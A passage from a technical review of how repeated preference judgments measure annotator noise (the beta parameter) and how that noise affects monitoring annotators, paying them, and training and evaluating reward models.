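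All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, fell into the first group. The researchers present this as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to assign cases to those categories. They also acknowledge that two causes can produce the same scores. The "Hello" ratings could come from a person who had no opinion, or from one who was unsure how to use the scale for such a trivial exchange. Asking the person to choose between two greetings, twice, would rule out the second possibility.

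### The 13-point gap and the changed labels

In the paper's best-known results, removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points, according to the abstract. Both results come from PluriHarms and use a different measure of inconsistency, which is not based on repeats.

The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

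inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of her ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator rates requests on the same theme more alike than requests picked at random. The researchers take this as a sign of stable preferences, but requests on one theme can differ greatly in seriousness. An annotator might give 20 to a question about how shops prevent theft, 50 to one about how thieves avoid cameras, and 80 to a request for a plan to rob a particular shop. Her ratio will be higher than that of someone who gives all three an 80, even if she would give the same ratings a week later.

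Annotators with a ratio below the median rated requests an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the others did. If both halves contributed the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers don't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. If the figure combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of the labels.

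The experiment also doesn't measure how many labels change when a random half of the annotators is removed. Some prompts have ratings split almost evenly around 50, so removing any half could change their labels. We would need this comparison before attributing the 17 label changes to inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues address one objection that a richer statistical model, with a separate noise level for each annotator and item, could absorb the inconsistency. They reply that answers with no opinion behind them need different treatment from answers that depend on the wording, and that the inconsistency is biased towards more lenient ratings. The first point is persuasive, since no value of the noise parameter β can explain why someone changed her answer. The second relies on the inconsistency ratio, so it needs confirmation from actual repeats.

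Another objection is that annotators are just inattentive. The reply is that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, although a person can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting. Critics also object that repeats are too expensive, and the reply is that even a small set of duplicates is informative. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

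### Using self-consistency to monitor annotators

Duplicates can also help a company decide which annotators to trust. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an alternative to having an expert check the work. There are no correct answers to compare an annotator's preferences with, and an expert may have different tastes.

In their procedure, the company takes a random sample of n comparisons from an annotator's workload and shows her each one twice. It uses the number of matching answers to decide whether she is careful often enough. For example, it might want to distinguish someone who is careful on 95% of comparisons from someone who is careful on 80% or fewer.

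To connect the count to care, Liu and colleagues assume that she considers a comparison properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Coin flips match half the time. Even when she is careful, she may waver, and her answers then differ with probability δ/2. The chance of a match is therefore

1 − r = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

and solving for η gives

η = (1 − 2r)/(1 − δ)

If 10% of her answers reverse and careful people never waver (δ = 0), she is careful on 80% of comparisons. If δ is 0.1, the same reversal rate gives 89%. The company has to get δ from another source, because repeats determine only the product η(1 − δ), just as they determine only the product of β and D. The 68% self-consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would fit people who never waver but are careful on only 36% of comparisons, or equally well people who are always careful and have δ = 0.64.

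The formula also assumes that a lapse affects both presentations of a comparison. If lapses occur independently, like the trembles described earlier, a lapse rate of 10% gives a reversal rate of 9.5%. With δ = 0, the formula would then estimate that the annotator is careful 81% of the time, although the correct figure is 90%.

### When duplicates beat an expert

The formula for an expert check has the same form. The annotator agrees with the expert with probability 1/2 + ηc/2, where c measures how far their tastes coincide. To calculate c, the company averages 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) over all comparisons, where p is the probability that a careful annotator picks A and q is the probability that the expert does. If each of them picks the more popular reply 80% of the time in every comparison, c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36.

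Duplicates are more informative when 1 − δ is larger than c, that is, when a careful annotator agrees with herself more often than with the expert. This is likely when tastes differ a lot, and less likely when most comparisons have an obvious winner.

Duplicates can have a large advantage over expert checks. By the formula for statistical information in Liu and colleagues, if an annotator is careful 90% of the time, an expert check with c = 0.4 needs about seven times as many items as a duplicate check with 1 − δ = 0.8 to estimate η equally well. But if δ is really as high as 0.64, then 1 − δ is 0.36, and duplicates are no better than this expert check.

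Liu and colleagues applied their analysis to four preference datasets. In three of them, even an ideal expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 items to judge an annotator with reasonable accuracy, which is a lot for someone who labels perhaps 1,000 items a week. Far fewer were enough in the fourth, where most comparisons had a clear winner. Duplicates did better over a wide range of sample sizes, particularly in the dataset with the most evenly split preferences. However, the researchers assumed several values of δ for this comparison and did not measure how often real annotators reverse their choices.

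Duplicates also add more work than they seem to. With δ = 0.2, a careful share of 95% gives matches on 88% of repeats, and a share of 80% gives matches on 82%. To tell these apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the company needs about 380 duplicates. That would add more than a third to a workload of 1,000 items, although ordinary annotators would do the extra work instead of experts.

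### Paying for consistent answers

Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should use the count of matching duplicates to set pay. The company can't see how careful an annotator is, and care takes effort, so she may put in less than the company wants. They consider two kinds of contract. In a binary contract, she receives a base salary plus a bonus if at least k of the n duplicates match. In a linear contract, her pay rises steadily with the share that match.

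They compare both contracts with an ideal case in which the company can observe her care directly. With a linear contract, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of duplicates, so four times as many duplicates cut the loss to a quarter. With a binary contract, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 duplicates to 400 cuts it to about 44%. The binary contract's bonus gives the annotator little reason to improve once she is comfortably above the threshold, whereas a linear contract rewards every additional match.

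Both results assume that a careless annotator flips a coin. A real one could instead follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply, which takes almost no effort and doesn't require reading the replies. Her duplicates would match 100% of the time, compared with 95% for a careful annotator with δ = 0.1. She would therefore earn more than the careful annotator under a linear contract and be more likely to get the bonus under a binary one.

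Even an honest annotator can score well on repeated items while judging something other than what the company intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Paying for matches also gives annotators a reason to write down or memorize their earlier answers instead of judging more carefully.

Swapping the sides on the second presentation exposes an annotator who always picks the left-hand reply, but not one who always picks the longer reply. The company can test for the second habit with comparisons in which the shorter reply is clearly better, for example because the longer one repeats itself or gets a simple fact wrong. It can also check how well length alone predicts an annotator's choices. A strong link justifies a closer look, but some careful people prefer longer answers, so the company shouldn't cut anyone's pay on that evidence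 alone.

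## Planning the repeats and using the result in reward learning

Suppose a researcher can pay for 1,000 judgments of chatbot replies. She hires 20 annotators, and each compares 45 pairs of replies and then judges five of them again. This gives her 900 first answers and 100 repeats. She picks the five pairs at random before each annotator starts, uses different pairs for different annotators, and shows the repeats in a later session to limit the effect of memory.

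### What 100 repeats can measure

If 25 of the 100 answers change, r is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.043. The scaled difference |x| is 1.76, with a standard error of about 0.25. A 95% interval for |x| runs from 1.3 to 2.3, so the odds of the usual choice could be anywhere from just under 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

Even this interval is too narrow if some annotators are more consistent than others. Let ρ be the correlation between the results (reversal or match) of two repeats by the same annotator. If each annotator does five repeats, this correlation multiplies the variance of r by 1 + 4ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error of r rises to 0.051 and that of |x| to 0.29.

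Spreading the repeats over more people reduces this problem, which is worst when one person does them all. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, one of seven annotators judged all 750 pairs of videos twice and gave matching answers on 673. That annotator's reversal rate of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.011, but we learn nothing about the other six. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build interactive worlds from videos, each rater got a single unannounced repeat. Eight of the 12 answers matched, so the 95% interval for the mismatch rate runs from about 0.10 to 0.65.

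Our researcher can't measure the reversal rate of any individual annotator among her 20. If all of them had a true reversal rate of 0.25, we would still expect about five to have no reversals in their five repeats and about two to have at least three. A manager who rewarded the first group and dismissed the second would be acting on chance differences. Reducing one annotator's standard error to 0.05 takes 75 repeats, which is more than the 50 judgments each annotator makes.

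She can instead move each annotator's rate towards the average:

estimate = 0.25 + w × (own rate − 0.25), where w = 5ρ/(1 + 4ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, w is 0.36, so someone with no reversals gets an estimate of 0.16 and someone with three gets 0.38. This is a simple version of the hierarchical model described earlier. But 20 annotators with five repeats each give only a rough estimate of ρ. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance in the number of reversals would be 1.14, compared with 0.94 if they all had the same rate, and the standard error of that variance is about 0.3. Unless she knows ρ from an earlier project, she should report the pooled rate and make no claims about individuals.

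### What the repeats cost

The researcher could have used those 100 judgments on new pairs. Standard errors in a reward model shrink roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so having 900 answers on new pairs instead of 1,000 makes them about 5% larger.

The true loss is a little smaller, because a repeat also gives some information about which reply people prefer. If two annotators disagree on 42% of pairs, the correlation between one annotator's two answers is 1 − 0.25/0.42 = 0.40. Two such answers are worth 2/(1 + 0.40), or about 1.4 answers from different people, so a repeat is worth about 0.4 of an answer from someone new. Counting repeats at that value reduces the loss of precision to about 3%. But asking another person about the same pair is usually less useful than asking about a new pair, so the loss is probably between 3% and 5%.

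That is a small loss in exchange for an estimate of noise, but further repeats soon become hard to justify. With 200 repeats, the standard error of |x| falls from 0.25 to 0.17, but the reward model could lose as much as 12% of its precision.

### Which comparisons to repeat

The pairs most useful for training a reward model are poor choices for measuring noise. The formula for statistical information in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) implies that one answer is most informative about a reward difference when the choice is close to 50–50. Research on which pairs to label reaches similar conclusions. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reports better results from labelling pairs with small predicted differences in reward, though the labels came from a program and the experiments did not account for the extra effort people need to judge close pairs. *Reviving The Classics*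 (2025) recommends pairs that differ in many features but are not trivially easy to judge.

When the repeated comparisons are near-ties, however, the reversal rate barely changes with β. For a fixed utility difference, β is proportional to |x|, so the relative error of β is the standard error of |x| divided by |x|. The table compares the two uses of an answer.

| Reversal rate of the pair | Probability of the usual choice | Information about the reward from one new answer, compared with an exact tie | Relative standard error of β from 100 repeats |
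|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.66 | 90% | 53% |
| 0.40 | 0.72 | 80% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.11 | 0.94 | 22% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 10% | 13% |

Pairs with reversal rates between about 0.1 and 0.25 are best for measuring β. Easier pairs look nearly as good in the table, but they reverse so rarely that trembles would cause many of the reversals.

Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the researcher has to predict difficulty from a provisional reward model or from other people's votes. She shouldn't use the annotator's own first answer, because choosing pairs based on that answer distorts r. Suppose she predicts that 30% of her pairs are hard, 40% are middling and 30% are easy, and the groups' true reversal rates are 0.42, 0.25 and 0.08. The average across all pairs is 0.25. If she takes half the repeats from the hard group and a quarter from each of the other two, the raw rate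 will be about 0.29. To recover 0.25, she has to weight each group's rate by its share of all pairs.

Dividing the repeats among the groups in proportion to their size lowers the standard error of the overall rate only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.041. The greater benefit is that she can see how r changes with difficulty, although the standard errors within the groups are 0.05 to 0.09.

### What β changes in a reward model

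Developers often leave β out of the logit rule, as Ghosal and colleagues note, which amounts to setting it to 1. The reward model then learns a score R for each reply such that

R(A) − R(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = βD

The learned scores are therefore utilities already multiplied by β, plus a constant. If our researcher sets β = 1.76 in the model and refits it, every difference in score shrinks by a factor of 1.76, but the ranking of the replies stays the same. If she only wants a ranking and one β applies to all her data, she gains nothing from the repeats.

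The size of the scores matters when another part of the system has a fixed scale. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high score while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the usual penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(R/λ)

Suppose tired annotators have a β one-third lower than rested ones. All the scores fall by a third, so the chatbot changes less in training, although people's preferences are the same. If the developer has measured the ratio using repeats, she can lower λ by a third to compensate. The same problem arises when she subtracts a penalty in fixed units from the score, such as a set amount for each word.

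Differences in β within the data can change the ranking of replies. Suppose replies A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 2. A careful annotator with β = 2 compares A with B and picks A 88% of the time. A careless annotator with β = 0.5 compares C with B and picks C only 73% of the time. A reward model with a single β will wrongly rank A above C. If both annotators also judged some of the same pairs repeatedly, the researcher can use those repeats to estimate that the careless annotator's β is a quarter of the careful one's. She can then correct the scores so that C ranks first. The estimate assumes that both annotators see the same utility differences in the shared pairs.

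*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model of this kind, in which each annotator has a parameter that is 1 for someone who follows the standard logit rule and 0 for someone who answers at random. Our researcher can't fit this parameter for each of her 20 annotators with only five repeats per person, but she could compare two groups, such as new and experienced annotators. If each group supplies 50 repeats and reverses about a quarter of them, the ratio of their βs has a standard error of about 28%. She would detect a ratio of 2 but could easily miss one of 1.5.

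An estimate of β would also help her decide whom to ask. The information in an answer to a near-tie is proportional to β², so four answers from someone with half the β give about as much information as one from the more careful annotator. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method's statistics, the value of a question depends on both the comparison and the person who answers it, and some learning algorithms choose both together.

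The noise level may also affect which kind of reward model to use. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varied β from 0.5 to 10 in simulated labels. The standard logit reward model did better than a simpler classifier when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but worse when the labels were noisier. If everyone makes random errors at the same rate, a 10% error rate corresponds to a reversal rate of 0.18. Our researcher's reversal rate of 0.25 is higher, so the classifier would be the better choice if the result holds for real annotators.

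### The evidence that fitting β helps

In an early study, Ghosal and colleagues showed that a fitted β can improve reward learning. They simulated people who helped a robot find its way across a grid by comparing two routes, demonstrating a route or stopping the robot. The learner estimated β with the calibration method described earlier and then used five pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. When the feedback was noisy, the fitted β produced much less regret than β = 1 and did about as well as the true β.

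A single β mattered here because the learner had few answers and considered a fixed set of 1,000 possible rewards, which set the reward scale in advance. Suppose a person has β = 0.5 and the learner is deciding between D = 1 and D = −1. The person answers correctly 62% of the time, so if asked five times, they have a 28% chance of giving more wrong answers than right ones. In those cases, a learner that assumes β = 3 would be at least 95% sure of the wrong reward. With the correct β, a three-to-two majority would raise its confidence to only 62%.

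Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If people never make mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner uses. When they do, a high β makes the learner reject the true reward too quickly. Our researcher's interval for |x| ran from 1.3 to 2.3, so a cautious choice would be a β from the lower part of the range.

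Setting β too low can still hurt when the learner chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people were very accurate in comparisons (β = 10) and very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how useful comparisons were and often chose the wrong kind of feedback.

The fitted β also reduced regret for some systematic errors. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the best moment of a route, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, a learner using the fitted β often did much worse than one with an exact model of the error.

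In a small human study, seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The learner estimated β from four of the rewards before inferring the fifth. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

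These experiments support measuring β, but they don't yet support using repeats to measure it. Repeats miss systematic errors that calibration would detect, so they will often overestimate β, which is more harmful than underestimating it.

### A different β for each answer

In 2026, Horter and colleagues proposed a method that gives a label a lower β if a language model flags it as possibly influenced by a cognitive bias. Their main test used questions with known answers and simulated labels, with three biased labels for every correct one. Before training, the chatbot answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Training with a separate β for each label raised this to 67.6%, while training with a fixed β lowered it to about 1.7%, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

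A short calculation explains why. When a reward model sees no difference between two answers, each label pushes their scores apart with a force proportional to its β. On each question, three labels push towards the biased answer and one towards the correct answer. A model that can fit each question separately will therefore prefer the correct answer only if

β(correct labels) > 3 × β(biased labels)

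Any fixed β is the same for biased and correct labels, so the biased answer wins. With five biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer wins only if its labels have a β more than five times as high. Accuracy fell to 53.5% in this case.

The method also depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised in more than 85% of pairs, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised in less than 55% of pairs, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also needed examples with known answers to correct the judge and tune the method. Repeats can't replace those examples, because a learner that set β from reversal rates would give more weight to consistently biased labels.

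Several other projects from 2026 come close to using repeats in a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding answers that show no stable preference, or giving them less weight, but whether this helps is still unknown. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights the training data by reliability, inferred from disagreement between annotators. An annotator with unusual tastes could therefore get a low weight even if she always answered repeated comparisons the same way.

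In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people chose which actions they would like a robot to take in 1,800 everyday scenes, and each person answered 20 of the scenes twice. The paper tested how well existing models predicted each person's choices, and its overall score gave more weight to people who answered more consistently. This weighting is reasonable if inconsistent people are careless, but it may also raise the score, because consistent people are easier to predict. Also, 20 repeats measure each person's consistency only roughly.

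No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated β from repeats and then trained a reward model with it. A fair test would compare how well three models predict new answers: one with a single β, one with a β for each group or condition estimated from repeats, and one with those same βs estimated from ordinary answers. Repeats are worth collecting only if the second model predicts better than the third.

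### Checking a model's predictions

Repeats can also test an already trained model, as long as the model's probabilities and the repeats measure the same kind of variation. Suppose a reward model trained on many people predicts that 70% of answers will favour reply A. If each person had a 70% chance of choosing A, 42% of repeats would reverse, but our researcher's annotators reversed only 25%. The model may still be accurate about the population, because stable differences between people also lower the reversal rate.

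To check a model of the population, a researcher should collect one answer from each of many people. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models to report the share of people who prefer each reply, and uses the average answer of several annotators as the target. The variance of this average is inversely proportional to the number of annotators. Averaging ten answers from one person would instead estimate that person's own probability of preferring each reply.

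Repeats are the right test for a model that predicts an individual's answers. A researcher can sort the comparisons by predicted log-odds and check whether the reversal rate in each group matches the average predicted value of 2p(1 − p). If people reverse more often than predicted, the model is overconfident. Fewer reversals than predicted may come from memory or from stable tastes that the model has missed.

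### How accurate a prediction can be

Even a perfect model can't predict every answer a noisy person gives. It does best by predicting the person's usual choice, which is right with probability (1 + √(1 − 2r))/2 on a comparison with reversal rate r. Its accuracy over many comparisons is the average of this probability, which depends on how r varies across them.

For any r between 0 and 0.5, √(1 − 2r) is at least 1 − 2r, so the ceiling on accuracy can't be lower than 1 − r. It also can't be higher than the formula's value at the average r, because the curve bends downward and any variation in r lowers the average. The ceiling therefore satisfies

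1 − r ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2r))/2

where r is now the average reversal rate. With r = 0.32, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if every comparison is equally difficult. It is 68% if the person flips a coin on 64% of comparisons and is certain about the rest.

For our researcher's average rate of 0.25, the limits are 75% and 85%. If the true rates for her hard, middling and easy pairs are 0.42, 0.25 and 0.08, and the pairs within each group are equally difficult, the ceiling is 84%.

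These limits apply to a model that has information about the annotator's tastes. If a model has information only about the population's preferences, we replace r with the disagreement between two people. When that disagreement is 0.42, the limits are 58% and 70%.

Predicting a majority vote is a different task with a different accuracy ceiling. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers voted on pairs of AI-generated designs. The paper treats the average share of votes for the winning design, 0.741, as a natural upper bound for a model that predicts the majority. But if all five designers voted at random, the average share would still be 0.69. If 70% of designers preferred one design in each pair, the average share would be about 0.75. A model that always picked the more popular design would then match the majority of the five votes 84% of the time. The paper's warning that any accuracy above 0.78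 is suspect may therefore be too strict.

We can extend the limits to questions with more than two options. If a person picks option k with probability p(k), her expected self-consistency is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the best possible accuracy is the largest p(k). That accuracy is at least the self-consistency and at most its square root.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used language models to predict how 1,052 Americans would answer a social survey. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. A model given their interviews and other survey answers predicted 72.8% of answers correctly, and one also trained on other people's answers to the same questions predicted 75.2%. By the formula, the ceiling is between 79.5% and 89.2%, so the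 better model is between 4 and 14 percentage points below it. If some participants changed their opinions during the two weeks, the ceiling could be higher, because a later change of opinion doesn't make the first answer harder to predict.

The formula needs a rate of exact matches, which studies don't always report. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gives an average test-retest accuracy of 81.72% for a survey of over 2,000 people, but this average combines exact matches on two-option questions with a measure of closeness for numerical answers. Someone who answers 50 and later 55 gets most of the credit for a match, so we can't convert the average into a reversal rate or a ceiling.
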